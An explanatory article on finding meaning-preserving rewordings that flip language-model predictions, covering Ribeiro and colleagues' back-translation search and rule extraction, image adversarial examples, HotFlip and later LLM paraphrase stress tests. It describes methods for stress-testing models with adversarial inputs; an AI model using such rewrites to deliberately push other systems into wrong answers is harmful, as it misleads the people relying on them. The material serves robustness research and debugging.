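# Meaning-preserving adversarial rewrites for debugging language models, compared with character-level perturbations

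## What does it mean for a model to be oversensitive to wording?

Oversensitivity is a fault in which a model's output changes although the meaning of the input has not. A system that answers questions may get one right, then get it wrong when somebody words it a little differently. A system that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable may change its verdict because the reviewer wrote "film" where another would have written "movie". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, described a way to search for such cases automatically, to generalise them into search-and-replace rules, and to retrain the model on the result. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.)

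In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues' slides, BiDAF, a neural network that answers questions about a paragraph, receives a passage on the Rhine. The passage gives the river's length, about 1,230 km, and the population of Cologne, the biggest city on its banks, which is more than 1,050,000. Asked "How long is the Rhine?", BiDAF returns 1,230 km. Asked "How long is the Rhine??", it returns "more than 1,050,000", which is Cologne's population, although a reader would take both questions to mean the same thing. Doubling the question mark spoiled 3% of the answers that BiDAF had got right on the validation data, the questions that developers keep out of training to check a model.

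Here, a model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input x into an output f(x), called a prediction even when it doesn't concern the future. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its calculation, so that the predictions match the answers in the examples. An investigator with white-box access can read the weights and compute gradients, which measure how much the error would change if each number in the input moved slightly. An investigator with black-box access can only submit inputs and collect predictions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, rates black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Ribeiro and colleagues also used only black-box access, so their method can be run on a model whose weights are secret.

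An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model's prediction changes even though the input still resembles the original. A paraphrase is a rewording that keeps the meaning. A flip is a correct prediction that becomes wrong when the input is changed. The definition deliberately excludes changes from wrong to right. Ribeiro and colleagues looked only at inputs that the model had handled correctly, so that every adversarial example they found would also be a mistake by the model. This holds only if the rewording keeps the meaning, and people can disagree about whether it does.

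### An idea from image recognition

The search for adversarial examples in neural networks began with images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it assign a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its permitted range, and they always found one. With AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, they altered a random selection of photographs so that the network labelled every one an ostrich, though the altered photographs were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

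In a comparison on handwritten digits, the direction of a change to the image mattered far more than its size, which suggests that the networks weren't simply bad at coping with noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, the network still classified 51% of them correctly. It classified none of the adversarial digits correctly, even though they looked almost untouched.

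Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why tiny changes to an input can change a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by a tiny amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every move increases the sum. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the sum grows by εmn. An image has many pixels, so the total can be large even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ten thousand inputs and ε = 0.007, the sum grows by seventy times the average weight. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same method to work. Changing each pixel value by 0.007 was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet,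 a large image classifier. In the best-known example, the network correctly labelled an image of a panda with 57.7% confidence, then labelled the altered image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Calling a changed prediction a fault requires a reason why the prediction should have stayed the same. For images, that reason is unusually strong. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, so they discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that it makes no sense for a classifier to respond to a change smaller than the precision of its input. Szegedy and colleagues argued that a tiny perturbation cannot change which object a picture shows. An investigator can therefore measure the change, keep it below a threshold, and be confident that the correct answer is still the same.

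Text has no such threshold. Words and letters are discrete, so a letter can't be moved 1/255 of the way towards the next one. NIST lists this among the main difficulties of the field, along with the requirement that an altered text should respect the meaning of the original. Any edit is visible, and its size is a poor guide to its effect. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, as Ribeiro and colleagues observe, while other added words make no difference to the task. The same is true of characters. Adding the second question mark in the Rhine example doesn't change the question, but changing 1880 to 1881, also a one-character edit, makes a different claim about history.

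A small change to an image is usually also invisible and harmless to the meaning, but a change to text can have one of these properties without the others. Ribeiro and colleagues required rewrites to preserve meaning but let them be visible, which they saw as an advantage for debugging. They regarded adversarial images as a security concern more than as bugs, because doctored pixels hardly ever arise unless an attacker puts them there. Rewordings arise all the time without an attacker. In an example from their slides, a model that answers questions about photographs is given the question "What type of road sign is shown?" and correctly answers that it is a stop sign. When the question begins with "Which type" instead, the answer becomes "Do not Enter".

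### Oversensitivity and overstability

Ribeiro and colleagues take the term oversensitivity from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which contrasts it with another fault, overstability. An oversensitive model treats two inputs as different when they mean the same thing, while an overstable model fails to distinguish inputs that differ in meaning. Jia and Liang illustrate overstability with "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which share most of their words but report different events. A model that matches words without tracking who did what will hardly distinguish them.

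To test for overstability, Jia and Liang took paragraphs with questions attached and added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asked for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A version of BiDAF that combines several copies of the network correctly answered John Elway, but it answered Jeff Dean after they added a sentence about a quarterback of that name who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the predicted and true answers, fell from 75% to 36%. Human readers lost only 3.4 points when Jia and Liang added a single sentence chosen without reference to any model, so the additions had not made the questions unanswerable.

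In Jia and Liang's test, an added sentence changed the model's answer but not the correct one, which looks like oversensitivity. But they classified the fault by its cause, which was that the model could not tell the sentence that answered the question from one that only shared words with the question. In 96.6% of the failures, the model took its wrong answer from the added sentence, which fits their reading. Counting changed answers is not enough to distinguish this fault from oversensitivity, because one also has to know what the edit did to the meaning.

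A model that answered "1,230 km" to every question would never be oversensitive, because no rewording could change its output, but it would be useless. Stability under rewording is therefore desirable only if the model also responds to changes in meaning.

Jia and Liang knew that a test for oversensitivity in language would be the closer counterpart to the work on images, and that it would require paraphrases. They did not try to generate paraphrases automatically, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, which makes a reliable paraphrasing program hard to build. Paraphrases had to be reliable because Jia and Liang required, for any adversarial test, that a human judge still accept the recorded answer as correct for the altered input. If a faulty paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, a different answer from the model is not an error. An added sentence is easier to control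 because it only has to avoid contradicting the answer, which Jia and Liang ensured with hand-written rules and paid workers who corrected and filtered the sentences. A year later, Ribeiro and colleagues used machine translation to generate paraphrases.

### Why held-out accuracy misses the fault

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples it did not see in training. This helps them detect a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it is much less effective at detecting oversensitivity. They usually gather the test data the same way as the training data, often by splitting a single collection, so phrasings missing from one set tend to be missing from the other.

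The training questions about photographs, for example, all begin with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How". Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the model's trouble with "Which" questions to their absence from the training data. A test set collected in the same way would also lack "Which" questions, so a model could score well on it without anyone noticing the problem.

Ribeiro and colleagues add that practitioners consistently overestimate how well their models will generalise. They cite Patel and colleagues' *Investigating Statistical Machine Learning As A Tool For Software Development* (2008), which drew on interviews with eleven researchers and a study of ten participants at work, a narrow base for a claim about practitioners in general. Later measurements of test sets provide stronger evidence. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) found that scores tend to be higher where the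 test text resembles the training text. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) cites a result for BART, a language model that had to answer questions without a document to consult. Its accuracy on one popular set of questions was 76% where the test overlapped with the training data, and below 2% where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. This concerns unfamiliar facts at least as much as unfamiliar wording, and answering without a document is an extreme case, but it shows that a single average can hide large differences in accuracy.

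Averaging would hide many of these faults even if the test data contained the awkward phrasings. Suppose one user in a hundred types a double question mark, and this spoils 3% of the answers that would otherwise be right. The loss is then three correct answers in ten thousand, which nobody would notice in an accuracy figure. A fault that rare may not deserve much attention, but a fault triggered by "Which" questions is much harder to dismiss, because people ask them every day.

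Accuracy on reworded questions is more informative, but it can also understate the instability. Rewording sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, and these gains cancel part of the losses. Counting the individual answers that change avoids this problem. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found changes in both directions in two small language models far more recent than BiDAF, and the accuracy of both models still fell by 6 to 10 percentage points under paraphrase.

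*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) recommends a test set that nobody has consulted during development as the closest available stand-in for real-world performance. It also warns that small changes in the wording of an instruction can substantially shift a language model's score. Held-out accuracy estimates how often a model is right on inputs like those already collected, so finding out how it responds to different wording requires testing it on reworded inputs.

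### The three tasks

Ribeiro and colleagues did this for three tasks. In machine comprehension, BiDAF receives a Wikipedia paragraph and a question about it, and picks out the stretch of text that answers the question. In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question such as "What color is the tray?", and chooses among four possible answers. In sentiment analysis, a simple text classifier called fastText classifies remarks about films as positive or negative. The researchers trained it on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and tested it on sentences from IMDB.

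The experiments with human participants used only the photographs and the film reviews, where a person can quickly see whether a prediction is correct and whether two versions of the text mean the same thing.

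## How is a rewrite found that keeps the meaning but flips the prediction?

A semantically equivalent adversary (SEA) is a rewrite of one input that keeps its meaning and changes the model's prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues define it as a function of an input x and a rewrite x′:

SEA(x, x′) = 1 if SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′), and 0 otherwise.

Here f is the model under test, and SemEq(x, x′) equals 1 when the two texts mean the same thing. In one example, BiDAF reads a paragraph about court cases involving teachers. Asked "What has been the result of this publicity?", it correctly answers "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When "What has" is contracted to "What's", it answers "teacher misconduct". The two questions mean the same thing but get different answers, so the contracted question is a semantically equivalent adversary (SEA).

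Checking whether a rewrite changed the prediction takes two queries to the model, but checking whether it kept the meaning is much harder. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a reading-group post about the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, Nie (2019) reports an objection from the group's discussion that linguistics has no precise and objective definition of meaning, and that two sentences can serve equally well in a task without being synonymous. Ribeiro and colleagues use human judgment to decide what counts as equivalent, and during the search they approximate that judgment with a score computed from translation models.

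### Paraphrasing by translation

Ribeiro and colleagues needed a method that could both write paraphrases and score them, and they found one in *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation* (Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata, 2017). They decided against existing methods that score how similar two texts are by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent text, because these methods don't explicitly penalise unnatural sentences.

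The method relies on pivoting, which means translating through another language. If two English sentences translate into the same French sentence, they probably mean the same thing. The simplest version translates an English sentence into French and back. The translation back uses only the French sentence, so anything the French leaves out is lost.

Mallinson and colleagues therefore used several translations at once. They weighted each translation by the probability that the translation model assigned to it, rescaling the weights to add up to 1. A decoder, the part of a translation model that writes the output word by word, then computes probabilities for the next English word from each French sentence. The method takes the weighted average of these probabilities, chooses a word, and passes it to all the decoders before choosing the next one. For example, suppose two French sentences have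 weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their decoders give the word "film" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The combined probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41. With a second pivot language, the method also averages across the languages. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words in a rewrite gives P(x′|x), the probability of producing x′ from x.

Using many translations brought the probabilities noticeably closer to human judgment. Mallinson and colleagues compared them with ratings of 26,455 pairs of words and short phrases, each rated by five people. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical orderings, was 0.30 with a single French translation and 0.46 with 200. The best combination, German with Czech, reached 0.53, which is still only moderate agreement.

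Ribeiro and colleagues generated paraphrases using Portuguese and French as pivot languages. They trained their own translation models, which were fairly modest even for the time. They had 2 million sentence pairs for Portuguese and 1 million for French, whereas Mallinson and colleagues had 39 million for French.

### The search, step by step

The search first translates x into both pivot languages, then translates back with the combined decoders, using beam search to produce a list of English sentences. Beam search keeps a few of the most probable partial sentences, extends each by one word, keeps the best results, and repeats until the sentences are complete. The search then ranks the paraphrases by their semantic score, a number from 0 to 1, and tests the model on them in that order. It stops when the prediction changes or the score falls below a threshold τ.

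Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph and the question "What color is the tray?", which the model correctly answers "Pink". The highest-ranked adversary, "What colour is the tray?", changes the answer to "Green". So do "Which color is the tray?", "What color is it?" and the lowest-scoring of the four, "How color is tray?". Ribeiro and colleagues count the first two as equivalent to the original, regard "What color is it?" as close enough to be useful, and reject the last as ungrammatical. A user who wants one clear example can take the top adversary, while one looking for general patterns can collect several.

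Nie describes the procedure as trial and error. A white-box method can use gradients to estimate which edit is likely to affect the prediction most, but here the model's answers don't affect which paraphrases are tried next. This makes the search less efficient. However, the list of paraphrases depends only on the original sentence, so a tester could reuse it on any number of models. If no paraphrase on the list flips the prediction, some other rewording may still do so.

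### Why the score is a ratio

The probability P(x′|x) is an unreliable measure of how good a paraphrase is, because the paraphrase model distributes a total probability of 1 over everything it could generate from x, including x itself. When a sentence has many good paraphrases, they split that total, so even a perfect one can receive a lower probability than a mediocre paraphrase of a sentence with few alternatives.

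Nie shows how the problem arises by writing φ(x′|x) for the strength that the model assigns to a paraphrase before scaling, and dividing it by the sum of the strengths of all possible outputs. Calling that sum Z(x) gives

P(x′|x) = φ(x′|x) / Z(x).

Z(x) differs from one original sentence to another, so probabilities computed from different originals are on different scales. Ribeiro and colleagues solved this by comparing each paraphrase with the probability of getting the original sentence back unchanged:

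S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)).

Both probabilities contain the same Z(x), which cancels and leaves φ(x′|x) / φ(x|x).

Suppose a sentence has many good paraphrases, and the model gives a probability of 0.09 to both the sentence itself and one of the paraphrases. The paraphrase's semantic score is 0.09 / 0.09 = 1. Suppose the model gives another sentence 0.60 and a poor paraphrase of it 0.06, so the score is 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1. The two paraphrases have similar raw probabilities, but their scores differ by a factor of ten. If the poor paraphrase had received 0.12, its raw probability would have been higher than the good one's, but its score would have been only 0.2.

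Dividing by P(x|x) does not change the order of the paraphrases for any single sentence, apart from ties at the cap of 1, because it divides all their scores by the same number. The division matters when the same threshold is used for every sentence. The formula also implies that if the translation models give the original a low P(x|x), perhaps because it contains a rare word, a rewrite with a more common word can reach the maximum score without being accurate. Mallinson and colleagues had used a different correction, P(x′|x) / (P(x′|x) + P(x′|x′)), which accounts for how hard the rewrite itself is to recover, because rare sentences otherwise receive low probabilities whatever the source.

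To set the threshold τ, Ribeiro and colleagues generated candidate adversaries and asked crowd workers whether each was equivalent to its original. They then chose the τ that minimised the entropy of two groups, the rewrites above it and those below it. Entropy measures how mixed a group is, and it would be zero if the workers had accepted every rewrite above the threshold and rejected every one below it. The chosen τ is the best available by this measure, but many rewrites may still fall on the wrong side of it.

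The resulting threshold was τ = 0.0008. A rewrite can therefore pass even if it is 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence under the paraphrase model, and the poor paraphrase that scored 0.1 in the invented example would pass easily. So the score does not measure the percentage of meaning preserved. The low threshold is less surprising given that a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. If three words in a rewrite are each ten times less probable than the words they replace, and nothing else changes, the score falls to 0.001.

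### Can people find better rewrites?

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the search with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly sampled 100 inputs that the model had handled correctly for each of two tasks, one using film reviews and the other using questions about photographs. Three workers saw each input and had ten attempts to reword it so that the prediction changed but the meaning did not. After each attempt they learned whether the prediction had changed, and at the end they picked the successful rewrite closest to the original.

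The automatic method supplied its highest-scoring adversary for each input. In a third arrangement, workers chose the rewrite closest in meaning to the original from the method's top five. At least ten other workers then rated each proposed adversary from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning), viewing the photograph if the input included one. A rewrite counted as equivalent if its median rating was at least 4.

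With three workers for each of 100 inputs, there were 300 comparisons per task. Adding up the published outcomes gives the following numbers of successes out of 300:

| Task | Workers writing their own rewrites | Automatic method's top rewrite | Workers choosing from the automatic top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs | 101 (34%) | 108 (36%) | 135 (45%) |
| Film reviews | 76 (25%) | 78 (26%) | 99 (33%) |

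The fully automatic method did about as well as the workers, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe it the same way. Its leads of two points and one point are too small to be meaningful, because the standard error is about five points for a sample of 100 inputs. The method proposed one rewrite per input, and the table counts each rewrite three times, once against each worker, so its 108 successes represent 36 of the 100 inputs.

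Workers who chose rewrites from the automatic list did clearly better than those who invented their own. The semantic score often ranks a faulty rewrite first, but there is frequently a good one among the next four, and people recognise it easily.

Neither people nor the automatic method found every damaging rewording. At least one of them succeeded in 155 of 300 comparisons (52%) for the photographs and 123 of 300 (41%) for the film reviews. These percentages show how often someone looking for a damaging rewording can find one, but the study did not measure how likely an ordinary user's rewording is to spoil an answer.

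In about a third of the comparisons, either the workers or the automatic method succeeded, but not both, because people and the translation models reword sentences differently. The automatic rewrites averaged 6.2 character edits from the original for questions about photographs and 9.0 for film reviews, while the workers' rewrites averaged 18.1 and 43.3. The automatic method found small changes that the workers missed, such as "Where are the males?" for "Where are the men?", or "What sort of meat" for "What kind of meat". In one film review, contracting "They are" to "They're" was enough to flip the prediction.

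The workers restructured sentences, turning "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?". In one review, they changed "was a huge disappointment" to "did not deliver what I hoped". They also used the photographs, which the translation models could not see. One worker expanded "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?". On its own, the longer question is more specific than the original, but the judges could see the photograph and accepted the two as equivalent.

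Ribeiro and colleagues also compare their results with *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a white-box method that uses gradients to choose which letter or word to replace. They report that HotFlip could find meaning-preserving word replacements for about 1.6% of film-review predictions, against about 33% for SEAs when workers chose from the top five. The automatic method alone reached 26%.

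The two numbers also come from different experiments. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only one or two replacements per sentence, required each new word to be similar to the old one and the same part of speech, and left very common words alone. They produced 41 adversarial examples, which they give as 2% of the correctly classified sentences. For 32 of the 41, at least four out of five readers agreed that the meaning had not changed. Those 32 are about 1.6% of the correctly classified sentences, which is probably where the figure comes from. They also used a different classifier and a different collection of reviews, and they asked readers whether the sentiment had shifted, which is an easier test to pass than a rating of 4 for sameness of meaning. The comparison supports the view that single-word replacement under strict rules yields few adversarial examples, but the size of the gap depends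 on much besides the two methods.

### Changing the structure of the sentence

Translation models tend to keep the structure of the original sentence, so the method could not produce the workers' most extensive rewrites. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) worked on this problem at the same time as Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. Their network takes a sentence and a description of the grammatical structure that the paraphrase should have.

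Iyyer and colleagues trained the network on more than 50 million English paraphrase pairs, which team members John Wieting and Kevin Gimpel had made earlier by translating the Czech half of a Czech–English collection into English. The team ran a parser, a program that analyses grammatical structure, over the pairs. The network then learned to produce the second sentence of a pair from the first sentence and the structure of the second. A user only has to supply a template containing the top two levels of a structure. For "She drove home", the template specifies a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A second network expands the template into a full structure, and the paraphrase network fills in the words.

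Not every template suits every sentence. When Iyyer and colleagues forced "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into an unsuitable one, they got "look at the time the thief comes". They therefore discarded outputs that shared too few word sequences with the original or scored below 0.7 on an embedding-based measure of similarity. Crowd workers then rated 100 of the remaining pairs, judging 62% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19% ungrammatical paraphrases and 18% not paraphrases at all. The figures for ordinary back-translation were 65%, 17% and 18%, so controlling the structure had reduced quality only slightly.

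Iyyer and colleagues tried the paraphrases on two tasks: classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and entailment, which here meant deciding how two sentences are logically related. They generated paraphrases of each sentence from ten templates, and counted an example as broken if the model was right about the original but wrong about at least one paraphrase. The controlled paraphrases broke 41.8% of the film-review examples, against 20.2% for the ten best back-translations. On entailment the figures were 33.8% and 20.4%. Changing a sentence's structure therefore exposes many errors that changing its vocabulary does not, though Iyyer and colleagues called even the back-translation results alarming.

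These percentages include rewrites that people would reject, so they are not comparable with the 26% that Ribeiro and colleagues obtained on film reviews. To check how many rewrites kept their original label, Iyyer and colleagues asked three workers to relabel 100 adversarial examples from each method. For film reviews, the workers' labels matched the original for 77.1% of the controlled paraphrases and 68.1% of the back-translations. For entailment, the match rate was slightly higher for back-translations (81.0%) than for controlled paraphrases (77.7%).

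This procedure checks the label but not the meaning, because the workers never compared a paraphrase with its original. One review praised a film as "moody, heartbreaking" and shot in a natural style. The paraphrase kept the natural style but dropped both adjectives. A reader might well label both versions positive, in which case the classifier was wrong to call the paraphrase negative. Checking the label is therefore enough to find mistakes, but not to show that a model is oversensitive, because the classifier may have responded to the missing words. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar criticism, noting that Iyyer and colleagues do not explicitly reject paraphrases that change the meaning. The similarity filter removes some of these but evidently misses many, since nearly one pair in five is not a paraphrase.

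Iyyer and colleagues also added controlled paraphrases of the training sentences to the training data and retrained the models. The share of broken examples fell from 41.8% to 31.4% for film reviews and from 33.8% to 19.8% for entailment. Accuracy on the original test sets barely changed, from 83.1% to 83.0% for film reviews and from 82.1% to 82.7% for entailment. Retraining on back-translations reduced the share of entailment examples broken by back-translation from 20.4% to 11.2%, but on film reviews it barely helped and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. The models retrained on controlled paraphrases were tested with the same templates that had produced their new training sentences, so, as Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment shows robustness only to those templates.

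### From translation models to language models

The search by Ribeiro and colleagues favored small changes. It was also limited to single sentences, because the paraphrase models of 2018 were inaccurate on longer texts. In their reading-comprehension examples, they reworded the question and left the paragraph unchanged.

Later researchers simply instruct large language models to restructure a sentence. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) prompts a model for a paraphrase with different wording and structure but the same meaning, intent and sentiment. A second version of the prompt also requests a particular tone. Language models also do much of the checking. *SECA* (2025) searches for rewordings of multiple-choice questions that lead a model to give false answers, and it uses another model to compare each rewrite with the original. This second model checks that each question entails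 the other, that the rewrite neither adds nor omits information, and that the correct answer is the same. It returns 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise, so there is no threshold to set.

Which rewrites count as equivalent depends on the conditions used. The worker's question about suitcases "sitting on the shelf" adds a detail, so the rule in *SECA*, applied strictly, would exclude it, although people looking at the photograph accepted it. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a similar list of conditions but allows new information if it is important to the question and does not contradict it.

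If the same model writes and checks the rewordings, it may repeat its misunderstandings when checking. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write the rewordings, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether they meant the same as the originals. The rewordings also had to pass a smaller model trained to recognise entailment, which tested whether the original implied the rewording and whether the rewording implied the original.

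## How are single rewrites turned into rules, and what bugs did the rules find?

A semantically equivalent adversary exposes a mistake on one input. Searching thousands of inputs produces a long list of these mistakes, and Ribeiro and colleagues doubted that people would have the time or patience to read it, or would generalise well from it if they did. They therefore condensed the adversaries into semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs), search-and-replace rules that produce adversaries on many inputs.

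A rule has the form r = (a → c). It replaces the first occurrence of a, the antecedent, in a sentence with c, the consequent. For example, the rule (movie → film) turns "Great movie!" into "Great film!" and leaves sentences without "movie" unchanged.

### From one rewrite to several candidate rules

Suppose a model answers "What color is it?" correctly but gets "Which color is it?" wrong. The simplest rule replaces the shortest continuous stretch of text that must change to turn the first question into the second. Here only one word changes, so the rule is (What → Which).

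This rule is too broad because it would also turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", which is not English. The pair of questions doesn't show how much context the change needs, so the algorithm also proposes versions that include the neighbouring word on either side. Here, nothing comes before "What", so the algorithm adds only the next word, giving (What color → Which color). That rule is safe but too narrow to apply to questions such as "What type of road sign is shown?".

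The algorithm widens it by replacing words with part-of-speech tags, which are labels for grammatical categories. Ribeiro and colleagues assigned the tags with the software library spaCy. Some tags are coarse, such as NOUN and VERB, and others are finer, such as WP, which covers "what", "who" and "whom", or VBZ, which covers present-tense verbs like "is" and "has". Mixing words and tags in the antecedent gives more candidates, including (What NOUN → Which NOUN) and (WP color → Which color). A tag can appear in the consequent only if it matches one in the antecedent, since otherwise the rule would not specify which word to write. When (What NOUN → Which NOUN) is applied to "What type of road sign is shown?", "type" fills both NOUN positions.

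The algorithm repeats this for every adversary it has found, so it ends up with a large pool of candidates, many of them near-duplicates.

### The 90% filter

The next step removes rules that too often spoil the sentence. A candidate survives only if

E[SemEq(x, r(x))] ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.1.

Here r(x) is the sentence after the replacement, SemEq equals 1 when the semantic score reaches its threshold, and E is the average over the sentences that the rule changes. A rule that changes 200 questions must produce at least 180 acceptable ones. The plain rule (What → Which) fails this test because a verb follows "What" in so many questions. In their slides, Ribeiro and colleagues give "Which is the person looking at?" as an example of the damage. The version that requires a noun after "What" passes.

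The filter relies on the automatic score, which makes mistakes, so a person still has to read the final rules and reject the bad ones.

### Choosing a small set of rules

Far more rules survive the filter than anyone would want to read, so the user sets a budget of B rules. Picking the B rules that flip the most predictions could fill the budget with redundant rules, because they may all flip the same predictions. For example, (What NOUN → Which NOUN) flips every prediction that (What color → Which color) flips, because it makes the same change to those questions.

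Ribeiro and colleagues instead score the whole set of rules at once. They look for the set R, with at most B rules, that maximises

F(R) = Σₓ maxᵣ S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x)).

The sum runs over the inputs x that the model originally handled correctly, and the maximum runs over the rules r in R. SEA equals 1 if the rewrite counts as equivalent and changes the prediction, and S is the semantic score. So each input contributes the highest semantic score among the equivalent rewrites that change its prediction, or zero if no chosen rule produces one. A second rule that changes the same prediction adds nothing unless its rewrite has a higher score.

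An invented example with three rules and five inputs shows the effect. The numbers are the semantic scores of the rewrites that flip each input:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | Total on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | – | – | 2.4 |
| r₂ | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | – | – | 1.8 |
| r₃ | – | – | – | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

With a budget of two rules, ranking the rules separately would select r₁ and r₂. Their combined score is only 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.5, because r₁ already flips every input that r₂ flips, so r₂ adds only a slightly better rewrite of x₂. Choosing r₁ and r₃ gives 2.4 + 1.1 = 3.5 and exposes mistakes on all five inputs.

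Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used a greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the rule that increases F the most. In the example, it first adds r₁, which increases F by 2.4. Adding r₂ would then increase F by 0.1 and adding r₃ would increase it by 1.1, so the algorithm adds r₃, which gives the best pair.

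The greedy algorithm works well here because F is submodular, meaning that the amount a rule adds shrinks or stays the same as the set grows. On any single input, a new rule helps only by the amount its score exceeds the best score so far, and that best score can only rise as rules are added. F sums the best scores over all inputs, so a rule's total contribution cannot grow either. F is also monotone, meaning that adding a rule never lowers it.

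These two properties guarantee that the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Suppose the best set of B rules is worth V and the rules chosen so far are worth F. Adding every rule in the best set would gain at least V − F. Since a rule's gain shrinks as the set grows, the rules' individual gains also add up to at least V − F, so one of them must gain at least (V − F)/B. The greedy choice gains at least that much, which closes at least 1/B of the gap between F and V. After B steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)ᴮ of V, which is below 1/e, or about 37%. The guarantee is 75% for a budget of two rules and about 65% for ten.

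Greedy selection can still miss the best set. Suppose every score is 1, one rule flips inputs 1 to 4, another flips 1, 2 and 5, and a third flips 3, 4 and 6. If only two rules can be chosen, the greedy algorithm takes the rule with four flips first and ends with five inputs flipped, whichever rule it adds next. The other two rules together flip all six.

The objective also gives heavy weight to the semantic score. Because the threshold for equivalence is so low, a rule can flip a hundred inputs at a score of 0.001 each and still contribute only 0.1 in total, less than a rule that flips a single input at 0.9. This favours rules whose rewrites score as natural under the translation models, so the chosen rules do not necessarily flip the most predictions.

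### What the rules found in three models of 2018

Ribeiro and colleagues published rules for all three of their models: BiDAF, the photograph model and the film-review classifier. The table gives one example of each rule except the doubled question mark from the Rhine example. VBD is the tag for past-tense verbs, ADV for adverbs (including "where" and "how") and DET for words such as "the".

| Model | Rule | Changed text | Prediction before and after | Correct predictions flipped |
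|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | What VBZ → What's | What's the NASUWT? | Trade unions → Teachers in Wales | 2% |
| BiDAF | WP is → WP's | What's the oncorhynchus also called? | chum salmon → keta | 1% |
| BiDAF | What NOUN → Which NOUN | Which resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | coal → wool | 1% |
| BiDAF | What VERB → So what VERB | So what is a new trend in teaching? | Co-teaching → educational institutions | 2% |
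| BiDAF | What VBD → And what VBD | And what did Tesla develop in 1887? | an induction motor → laboratory | 2% |
| Photographs | What NOUN → Which NOUN | Which kind of floor is it? | Wood → Marble | 3.9% |
| Photographs | WP VBZ → WP's | Who's holding the baby? | Woman → Man | 3.3% |
| Photographs | color → colour | What colour is the jet? | Gray → Blue | 2.2% |
| Photographs | ADV is → ADV's | Where's the jet? | Sky → Airport | 2.1% |
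| Film reviews | is → was | It was a really good show to watch. | Positive → Negative | 4% |
| Film reviews | movie → film | Yeah, the film pretty much sucked. | Negative → Positive | 2% |
| Film reviews | film → movie | Excellent movie. | Positive → Negative | 1% |
| Film reviews | this → that | Now that is a movie I really dislike. | Negative → Positive | 1% |
| Film reviews | DET NOUN is → it is | It is terrible | Negative → Positive | 1% |

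Each rule alone flips few correct predictions, but the four rules for questions about photographs together flip more than 10% of them. Their separate rates sum to 11.5%, so they mostly flip different predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this a critical concern for anyone deciding whether to deploy the model.

The two question-answering models share two faults, even though one answers questions about paragraphs and the other about photographs. Both can give wrong answers when a question uses a contraction such as "What's" or the word "Which". Adding "So" or "And" to the start of a question, as people might in conversation, can also make BiDAF get a question wrong that it had answered correctly.

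Ribeiro and colleagues blame the photograph model's trouble with "Which" on a gap in its training data. *Visual7W* (Zhu, Groth and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the dataset the model was trained on, describes how the gap arose. Questions starting with "which" have a boxed region of the photograph as their answer, while all the others have answers in words. A model trained only to answer in words therefore never saw "which". This explanation doesn't simply carry over to BiDAF, which was trained on a different dataset, and Ribeiro and colleagues offer no explanation for that model.

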